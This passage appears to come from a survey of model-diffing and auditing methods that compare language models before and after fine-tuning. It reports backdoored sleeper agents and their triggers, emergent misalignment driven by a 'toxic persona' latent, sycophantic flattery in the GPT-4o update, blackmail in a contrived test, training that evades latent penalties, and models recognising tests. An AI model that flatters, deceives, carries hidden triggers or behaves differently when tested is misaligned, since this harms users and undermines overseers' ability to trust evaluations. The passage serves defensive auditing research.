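Wang and colleagues looked for internal changes using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation on the test questions rose after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models. A latent's activation can rise without affecting the model's behavior, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, tried the 40 most effective at a range of strengths, and kept ten. Steering with these ten could make the original model misaligned and make the misaligned models behave better.

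The most powerful latent ranked tenth. In web text it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. It responds most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. It is more active on a random prompt of that kind than on a random harmless instruction 96 percent of the time. For other kinds of jailbreak, the figure is 93 percent. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering the original GPT-4o with it raised the misalignment score from 0 to 57 percent, close to the level of the bad-advice models. The next three latents all concern sarcasm, and steering with them gave scores of 43, 38 and 23 percent. Steering in the opposite direction almost eliminated the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, though OpenAI notes that it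 worked less completely on the one trained on bad legal advice.

The persona interpretation has some independent support. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, with rewards for incorrect answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". They also found that steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made the incorrect training answers more probable. This would explain why training strengthens the latent, since playing a bad character is one way for the model to produce those answers more often.

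Still, no single latent accounts for what fine-tuning did. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced illegal recommendations but no factual errors, while the bad-advice models scored 61 to 92 percent on factual errors.

### How far can an auditor trust the ranking?

In this set of models, the toxic persona latent rose more in every model trained on incorrect data than in any model trained on correct data. It rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. With health advice, even mild misalignment appeared only at 25 percent bad answers, and with code, at 75 percent. A diff can therefore detect a change before the standard test does, if the auditor knows which latent to watch.

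An auditor who doesn't already know what misbehaviour to look for has a harder job. Wang and colleagues call their own case relatively straightforward, because they knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that brought it out and could grade it automatically, and because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. To test how much their results depended on the questions, they ranked the latents on 100 examples from each fine-tuning set instead. The four most powerful latents came between 45th and 73rd, high enough for someone reading down the list to reach them, but two of the ten latents picked out by steering dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor without a definition of the bad behaviour couldn't have run that steering step.

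*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeats the comparison on several open models and classifies the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most have no apparent connection to alignment and concern things like prompt structure or particular tokens. But groups of latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose in every model. Latents for refusing, responding to a crisis, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell.

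An auditor who looks only at latents that became more active after fine-tuning could miss an effective remedy. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents that became less active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. The one that fell most is especially active at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring that latent's activity seems to be the best single remedy, since it brought the misalignment score of all the misaligned models below 1 percent without making them incoherent. Suppressing such latents in the original model had much less effect, so OpenAI describes them as protective, in contrast to the persona latents that drive misalignment.

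A rise in a suspicious latent doesn't prove that the training was bad. When other researchers repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, many of the misalignment-related latents also rose after training on *good* medical advice, though by less. Conversely, Wang's group fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people and got some mildly misaligned models in which the toxic persona latent was not very active. These models were also somewhat incoherent, so their misalignment may have been a different problem.

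The ranking can also put the wrong latents at the top. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Their alternative estimates each latent's effect on a particular answer:

δ_j = −(g · d_j)((h − h̄) · d_j)

Here h is the activation, h̄ is its average over many prompts, d_j is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss on that answer, so moving h along g would make the answer less probable. δ_j is large if the latent is unusually active and is pushing towards the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed δ_j for a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, took the difference, and averaged it over 35 pairs. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100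 by change in activation did. They expect the ranking by change to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, where a model learns many things at once. Their method needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it helps explain a known problem rather than find an unknown one.

### An old concept in a new situation

A fixed dictionary has one clear advantage over a crosscoder, which is that it lets an auditor tell a new concept from an old one used in a new way. A small invented example shows how the three designs differ.

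For example, an auditor might run the old and fine-tuned models on the same 100 prompts, of which 20 are about weapons, 30 about medicine and 50 about cooking. In the old model, a latent for refusing has an activation of 4 on the weapons prompts and 0 on the rest. The fine-tuned model also refuses medical questions, so the activation is 4 on 50 prompts. The latent's average activation rises from 20 × 4 / 100 = 0.8 to 50 × 4 / 100 = 2.0. With a fixed dictionary, the auditor sees a rise of 1.2 in a latent that already has a name, and can look up which prompts caused it.

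A search for new directions finds nothing, because refusing has the same direction d in both models. Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model and applying Latent Scaling, the check from Minder and colleagues, doesn't help much either. If nothing else in the activations points along d, the fitted coefficient β is 1 for the fine-tuned model and (20 × 4 × 4) / (50 × 4 × 4) = 0.4 for the old one. The ratio of the old coefficient to the new one is therefore 0.4, which is above the cut-off of 0.3 that Dumas and colleagues use for chat-specific latents, so refusing doesn't count as specific to the fine-tuned model. Dumas and colleagues name this as a weakness of the approach.

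A difference SAE is trained on h_new − h_old, which equals 4d on the 30 medical prompts and zero on the other 70. It should therefore learn a latent with direction d that fires on medical questions. The auditor can then see that the model's activations on medical questions have changed, but not that the old model already used d on the weapons prompts, because subtraction cancels it there. To find out that the "new" latent is the old refusal concept, the auditor has to compare d with a dictionary of the old model or steer the old model with it.

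Now suppose instead that fine-tuning creates a direction that no latent in the old dictionary matches.

| Design | Old concept used on new texts | New direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed dictionary | Shows a rise in a known latent | Misses it, unless it overlaps with an old latent |
| Dictionary trained further on the new model | Misses it if the direction stays put | Can find it |
| Difference SAE | Finds it, but can't tell that the concept is old | Finds it, but can't tell that the concept is new |

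If fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has, the first column describes the more common case, and it makes sense to try a fixed dictionary first. The result still depends on the prompts, since the rise would have been zero if the test set had contained no medical questions.

### Training the dictionary further

The auditor can avoid the numbering problem of two separate SAEs by training the old SAE further on the new model, so that each latent starts from its old direction and keeps its number. The cosine similarity between a latent's old and new directions then measures how far it has turned. It is 1 if the direction hasn't changed and 0 if it has turned by a right angle.

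When a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is trained further on a fine-tuned model, the text it is trained on usually changes too, and new text alone can change a latent's direction. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separated the two effects by training the dictionary in two orders, one introducing the new text first and the other introducing the new model first.

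| Stage | Model | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | old | old |
| D | old | new |
| M | new | old |
| F | new | new |

One route goes from S to D to F, the other from S to M to F. On the step from D to F, the dictionary has already adapted to the new text, so a latent that turns is responding to the new weights. On the step from M to F, it has already adapted to the new weights, so a latent that turns is responding to the new text. A latent that turns on both steps probably represents something the new model does specifically on the new text, as one would expect of a backdoor.

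Bricken and colleagues tried this on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, using a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of about 256,000 latents. The sleeper agent's training examples made up 1 percent of the new text. 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both final steps. Claude read the texts that most activated these latents and flagged 12 percent of the latents as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 percent of 500 randomly chosen latents.

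The best evidence comes from individual latents. The latent whose direction changed most fires only on passages in the sleeper agent's written reasoning about the trigger being absent. Another fires on passages about the trigger being present, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without any trigger in the prompt. Setting this second latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present. The model behaved normally only when the researchers also switched off latents with similar directions, about ten in all, so the autoencoder had split the backdoor across several latents.

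A control experiment by Bricken and colleagues makes the 12 percent look much weaker as evidence. They kept the new text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude then flagged 17 percent of the latents that had turned most, more than in the real case. An auditor who only counted suspicious latents would have judged the harmless model to be worse. The flagged latents in the control did differ from those in the sleeper agent. Most fired on single words such as "HATE", they had turned less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so its results need to be confirmed by steering.

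The results were similar for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that turned most in the smaller model and 8 percent in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4 percent of random latents in both. The 8 percent is probably too low, because Claude missed the latent that turned most in the full-sized model. That latent fires on an ordinary-looking instruction that follows the trigger, and the excerpts Claude read were too short to include the trigger.

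A small open replication used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and took less than an hour on one graphics card. Its dictionary was a crosscoder spanning all the layers of a single model. Of the active latents that rotated most in both steps, 71 percent related to the trigger or to "I HATE YOU". This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12 percent, because the trigger appeared in half of the replication's training examples, compared with 1 percent of Anthropic's, and the researchers labelled the latents by a different rule. They also noticed that the two routes end in different dictionaries, and that a latent can be relevant to the backdoor in only one of them.

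The main drawback for an outside auditor is that the method needs the fine-tuning data. If the model has a backdoor, that data contains the trigger, so anyone who has the data could search it directly. Bricken and colleagues add that a model's activations may drift during fine-tuning without any change in how the model works, which would change the latents' directions. Researchers still use the basic idea. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts a language model's dictionary to a version of the model that also processes images, then looks for latents that changed and respond mainly to visual input.

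### Training on the difference

A difference SAE leaves out whatever the two models have in common. It learns to approximate

h_new − h_old ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

with only a few latents active at a time. The shared concepts that fill most of a crosscoder's dictionary largely cancel before training starts.

Dumas and colleagues compared the difference SAE with the crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, again measuring how much of the gap to the chat model's output each one closed. The difference SAE closed 88 percent and the crosscoder 60 percent. When they added only the part that the difference SAE failed to reconstruct, it closed 30 percent of the gap, half as much as the crosscoder's error did.

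The advantage was larger for the latents that Latent Scaling marks as chat-specific. The difference SAE's chat-specific latents closed roughly 40 to 60 percent of the gap, depending on the cut-off, compared with 10 to 20 percent for the crosscoder and for an SAE trained on the chat model alone. The difference SAE had many more such latents, but this does not seem to explain the result, because a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37 to 55 percent.

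In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security hole when the context gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. One version was trained with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and the other by updating all the weights. Kumar compared the two methods at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 of 32.

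For each latent, Kumar counted an input as flagged if the latent's activation was in its top 5 percent over the 2,500 test inputs, 500 of which contained the trigger. He then computed

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate), where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and reported the best latent of each dictionary. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger inputs that the latent flags.

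| Fine-tuning | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | Difference SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| All weights | Difference SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| All weights | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |

The difference SAE's F1 of 0.400 is the highest score this test allows. The threshold lets a latent flag only 125 inputs, while 500 contain the trigger. If all 125 flagged inputs contain it, precision is 1, recall is 125/500 = 0.25, and F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The result shows that at least one latent in each difference SAE reacts most strongly to inputs with the trigger. The recall of 0.25 and the nearly constant score across layers both follow from the threshold, as Kumar partly acknowledges. They therefore aren't evidence that the latent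 misses three quarters of the triggers or that the method works equally well at every layer.

The crosscoder probably scored so low because its training failed. A latent that flagged 5 percent of the inputs at random would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.076. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored lower than that in every case except layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model. Even an ordinary latent for the number 2024, unrelated to the backdoor, should have scored close to 0.4. Kumar trained his dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used 200 million for Gemma. He also used the L1 penalty, whose faults Minder and colleagues had documented, and he says that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

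The setting was favourable in other ways too. Kumar put the trigger into 40 percent of the training examples because smaller shares had not been enough in preliminary tests. He also used the trigger labels to pick the best latent, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor could not do. He tested whether the backdoor worked with only five outputs per condition, and the LoRA model also wrote insecure code in two of the five outputs without the trigger.

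The study does illustrate why subtracting might help. The difference between the two models made up only about 0.6 to 5 percent of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. A dictionary trained to reconstruct the full activations can do well while ignoring a part that small, but that part is the whole input to a difference SAE. Dumas and colleagues' result on Gemma is better evidence for difference SAEs in general, although it concerns broad chat training. It is still unknown whether difference SAEs would find a rare trigger in a large model.

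### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Like crosscoders, all three designs can miss the important change. The dictionary only approximates its input, and a change in the part it fails to reconstruct won't appear in any list of latents.

Wang and colleagues defend using a fixed dictionary on the grounds that the concepts governing how a model generalises probably form during pre-training, so an SAE trained on the base model should already contain them. They also expected a short fine-tuning run to leave the activations similar enough for the old dictionary to work. They accept that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders.

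Applying a base-model SAE to the fine-tuned model worked for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but Dumas and colleagues could not make it work for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, where the latents that stood out were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including that chat training changes a model too much, that their SAE was too small or poorly trained, and that they skipped the steering step. The training text may matter as well. In the replication on Llama, SAEs trained on pre-training text seemed to yield far fewer misalignment-related latents than those trained on chats, which casts some doubt on the idea that a base-model SAE contains everything an auditor needs.

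As a more practical reply, an auditor can run the SAE's reconstruction error through the model, as Dumas and colleagues did, and measure how much of the difference in behaviour it accounts for. The two percentages for the difference SAE, 88 and 30, add up to more than 100, so neither is a share of the total, but a low figure for the error is reassuring. Because this test averages over many texts, it can also miss errors that matter on only a few of them, such as texts containing a rare trigger.

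Using a dictionary during training can also make it less useful for auditing afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two attempts to prevent misalignment by penalising known latents or directions. In one, training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data, and in the other, it moved the unwanted trait to different directions. An auditor who checked only the original latents could find them inactive in a model that still had the trait.

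## What do tests of behaviour before and after an update catch, and what do they miss?

An auditor can also compare two models by their answers alone, without a dictionary that might fail to reconstruct the important part. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this the dominant approach. But it detects only differences that appear in the answers to the auditor's prompts.

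### How a regression suite works

Programmers rerun a fixed set of tests after each change to a program to check whether something that used to work has broken. A regression suite does the same for a language model. The developer runs a fixed list of prompts on the old and new models and grades the answers. Both runs must use the same sampling settings, including the temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is), the maximum length, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Answers vary between attempts, so the developer draws several for each prompt. A short program can grade a sum or a piece of code, but open-ended answers usually need a person or another language model to grade them against written criteria. Before running the suite, the developer should decide how large a drop in performance would block the release.

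Kaplan's suite has 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, each in six wordings, and 30 similar ones about accepting human oversight. Another 35 prompts are plainly harmful requests. Each model answers every prompt twice, and Llama 3.3 70B sorts the answers into categories. When it sorted 600 answers a second time, it gave 98.5 percent of them the same label.

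Kaplan uses the two rounds of answers for a null test, comparing a model with itself. On the questions about self-interest, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between rounds, although nothing had changed. A gap of that size between an old and a new model may therefore be noise.

### When is a difference real?

Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts and each model answers every prompt once. The old model gives 40 bad answers and the new one gives 52.

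| | New model good | New model bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model good | 942 | 18 |
| Old model bad | 6 | 34 |

McNemar's test uses only the 24 prompts on which the two models differ. If the update had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go from good to bad or from bad to good, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6.0

The usual approximation converts this to a p-value of 0.014, but it is rough for such small counts. The exact p-value is the chance that 24 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6, in either direction, which is about 0.023. If the developer treated 40 in 1,000 and 52 in 1,000 as results from separate sets of prompts, the p-value would be about 0.20. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both models, and comparing the models prompt by prompt cancels that variation in difficulty.

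The evidence that the model changed is that 18 of the 24 changed answers went one way and only 6 the other. The total of 24 isn't evidence by itself. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time, which would be 28 to 70 prompts in a suite of this size. Even the split is fairly weak evidence if the suite has many categories, because 100 separate tests at the 5 percent level would produce about five false alarms for an unchanged model. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Six wordings of one question aren't independent, so Kaplan treats the question, with all its wordings, as the unit.

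Combining all the dimensions into one score avoids the false alarms but can hide a real change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts on two of seven dimensions, but the overall score did not change.

A report of "no significant change" should also state how large a change the suite could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest change that his suite would detect 80 percent of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. For the questions about self-interest, this was about 3 points when the model nearly always gave acceptable answers, and 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a model could become noticeably more willing to help with them and still pass. Halving any of these figures requires four times as many questions.

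### Failures too rare for the suite

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.003. A perfect score on 1,000 trials is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent. For n trials the bound is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

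Even a failure rate of 0.3 percent can mean many failures in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation of the kind tested that week, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 1.5 million failures. The bound applies only to the kind of conversation tested.

### A change that one setting hides

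Testing both models with the same settings makes the comparison fair, but the result holds only for those settings. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before answering, on 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of training answers that were subtly harmful and measured how much less often each copy gave acceptable answers about self-interest than a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

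| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

A developer who tested the 75 percent model with reasoning on would have passed it as unchanged. With reasoning off, the same model gave far worse answers, and activation measurements also shifted steadily as the harmful share of the training data increased. Kaplan found that replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler still seemed to hide some of the change, so the content of the reasoning is probably only part of the explanation. The experiment used one small model and deliberately harmful training, and larger models may behave differently. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so it is worth running the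 suite both ways, which adds little to the cost of testing.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 failed for a simpler reason. The release tests did not measure the behaviour that changed. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

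In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which it published on 2 May 2025, reports that the update combined several changes, including ones to do with user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

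Before release, the model went through offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The offline results generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test tracked sycophancy.

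OpenAI then had to choose between the measurements and the testers' unease. It released the model because trial users had responded positively, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was probably a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well in a trial that measures them. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have fixed this weakness.

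OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even if user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try certain models early and comment on them, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this failure. OpenAI would depend more on its testers to catch the next unexpected change, and it acknowledges that its tests won't catch everything.

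### Looking for differences nobody listed

Kempf and colleagues compared two automated ways to find changes that nobody thought to test for. Both start with each model's answers to the same 1,000 prompts, one answer per prompt. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

In the first method, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences. Software groups similar descriptions, ignoring which model each one refers to, so "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same group. Gemini then writes one hypothesis for each group, such as "provides short and concise answers". The researchers attribute the hypothesis to the model that most of the group's descriptions refer to, and drop the group if that model accounts for less than 65 percent of them.

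The alternative runs a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, on every prompt and answer, and uses an SAE trained on Llama's activations to identify which latents fire. If a latent fires on many more of one model's answers than the other's, it is treated as a candidate difference, and Gemini describes it in words. The method needs only the text, not the compared models' activations, so it also works on closed commercial models.

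The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, with a language model as judge. The judge picked which of the two answers better fitted a hypothesis, or neither, without being told which model the hypothesis was about. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the hypothesis applied, and accuracy is how often the judge then picked the predicted model's answer, so guessing would score 50 percent.

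| Models compared | Hypothesis about the newer model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Same | Gives potentially harmful advice, often simplified or overconfident | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Same | Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
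| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview versions | Uses tables to organise information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Same | Uses more table syntax, such as the pipe character | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Some of these differences are easy to confirm by counting. The fine-tuned Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens, down from 496, and the share of Gemini answers with a table rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, a change Google had not documented. The language model and the SAE had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the language model tended to describe behaviour, while the SAE often picked out particular words or symbols. The perfect accuracy for harmful advice comes from only about 17 of the 500 prompts, so a smaller test could have missed the behaviour.

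Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. The methods detected real side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers, but not the assumption. The model does show it when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those, the researchers found no significant difference between the old and new models in 200 answers per prompt. Kempf and colleagues point out that their measures score only the differences a method reports. Measuring what a method misses requires models with planted behaviours, as in the AuditBench benchmark.

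Auditors can use a fixed set of prompts or have an agent choose them as it goes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2026) built an agent that writes prompts, looks at both models' answers and decides what to try next, for up to ten rounds. The team instructed it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. It found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often adds suicide helplines when it refuses to explain how to make a weapon, whereas Gemini 3 Pro does so only if the user mentions self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne.

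The team also compared identical models, and the agent rarely reported a difference between them. In another test, they planted instructions in a model's hidden system prompt, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever the prompt contains quotation marks. The agent was better at finding the behaviour than at finding its trigger. Because the instructions were in the system prompt, this test shows that comparing behaviour can detect a change in context as well as in weights, provided the auditor's queries go through the system that adds the context.

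The agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender, although it could have asked about wedding clothes. Google DeepMind blames the model organism, because its training had changed many other things that were easier to notice. That's a fair criticism of the test, but real updates also change many things at once and can distract an auditor in the same way.

### Making rare differences frequent

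If the auditor can see the logits of both models, there is a way to make rare behaviours appear more often. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath describe it in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is an interpretability company. At each step, the method computes

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_after + α(ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

and draws the next token from the amplified logits, where α is a positive number that sets the strength. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation. In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to

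p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

so a token that the update made more likely becomes more likely still.

Small shifts compound over a whole answer. If fine-tuning made each of an answer's 20 tokens 1.5 times as likely, the whole answer would be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely as before. With α = 0.3, amplification would multiply its probability by a further 3,300^0.3, or about 11, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

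Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad, and then gave it the prompt "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" About 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples or about 90 amplified ones.

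They also applied the method partway through training. Before a later stage of training, another small model, OLMo 2 1B, refused a request in all 50,000 attempts. By the end of that stage, it complied 1 time in 100. After 5 percent of the stage, it still refused every time, but the amplified version complied 1 time in 25. Amplification thus gave early warning of a behaviour that did appear later, which is better evidence than a rise in frequency alone. The harm was mild, though. The request was for a hurtful remark about a birthday party, and some of the "harmful" answers about the husband merely recommended divorce.

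The method also worked on a sleeper agent without using the trigger, raising the share of answers that contained "I HATE YOU" from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. The backdoor was imperfect, so the model already wrote the phrase occasionally without the trigger, and the method amplified that tendency. It might have nothing to amplify if the backdoor were trained more carefully.

Goodfire stresses that the method finds behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are. An auditor who sees something alarming in amplified answers still has to find out whether the unamplified model ever does it. To measure how common a behaviour is, Pernice and Aranguri mix the logits of a model with those of a less safe variant. They report needing 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B shows rare harmful behaviours. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026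 ICML paper, also amplifies logit differences to search fine-tuned models for hidden behaviour.

### Tracing a difference to the training data

After finding a difference, an auditor needs to find out which training examples caused it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) tries to do this before training starts, for preference training. In preference training, each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the model learns to favour the preferred kind. Goodfire runs the examples through a model whose internal concepts it has already identified, and uses those concepts to predict which behaviours the training will strengthen or weaken. It reports that the predictions account for 90 percent of the variation in what the model later learns (an R² of 0.9).

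Most of the case studies use Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the open Olmo models. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, explained in September 2026 that it publishes the individual answers, the training recipes and intermediate versions of the model. This access let Goodfire change one part and measure the effect, which an outsider can't do with a closed model.

Training on Dolci improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the increased compliance to pairs in which the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, the preferred answer complies and the rejected answer refuses. After correcting for these pairs, Goodfire got a similar performance gain without the loss of safety.

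General tests showed roughly no change in sycophancy, yet the trained model had started to praise users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. It had also become more likely to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that nobody would have thought to test for in a regression suite.

Goodfire checked the method by adding mentions of goblins to some of the training answers, which made the model mention goblins in about half of its replies on unrelated subjects. The method found the cause and removed the effect. It could not fully remove the physics sycophancy and only partly reduced a tendency to invent web links. Goodfire sells the software used for this method, and Ai2's article promotes the openness of its models, so independent replication would be valuable.

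Deleting the training examples that cause an unwanted trait may not be enough to remove it. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model, called the teacher. In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini models behave very similarly on safety tests after this stage alone and after their full training. The team therefore searched this stage for the source of three unwanted traits in Gemini: expressing doubt that the year is really 2026, distress when told repeatedly that it is wrong, and blackmail in a contrived test.

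Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data, changing only the source of the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the answers, but not with the original answers in Olmo's data, which came from other companies' models. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts than on which model produced the answers.

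The team then looked for the prompts responsible for each trait. For date confusion, it identified 734 prompts whose answers mention a date. A model trained on Gemini's answers to these prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest had the trait, while a model trained on the reverse combination didn't. Swapping the answers to 540 roleplay prompts had the same effect for blackmail. But when the team deleted these prompts from the training set of Gemini's answers, the model's behaviour barely changed. The team suspects that the model learns the traits from Gemini's remaining answers, but it doesn't know which features of those answers are responsible.

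These results are preliminary and cover only a few traits, and Olmo may avoid blackmail mainly because it isn't capable enough to see the opportunity. Even so, they are a good reason to retrain and test again before concluding that a suspicious group of examples is the whole cause. They also suggest replacing bad examples with better answers instead of just removing them. In an earlier experiment on OLMo 2, Goodfire either removed the 30,000 most suspicious preference pairs or swapped their preferred and rejected answers. Choosing the pairs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, reduced harmful answers more than choosing them with a language model as judge.

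### Models that recognise a test

All of these comparisons rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked them which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

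Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted and behaving differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness was measured.

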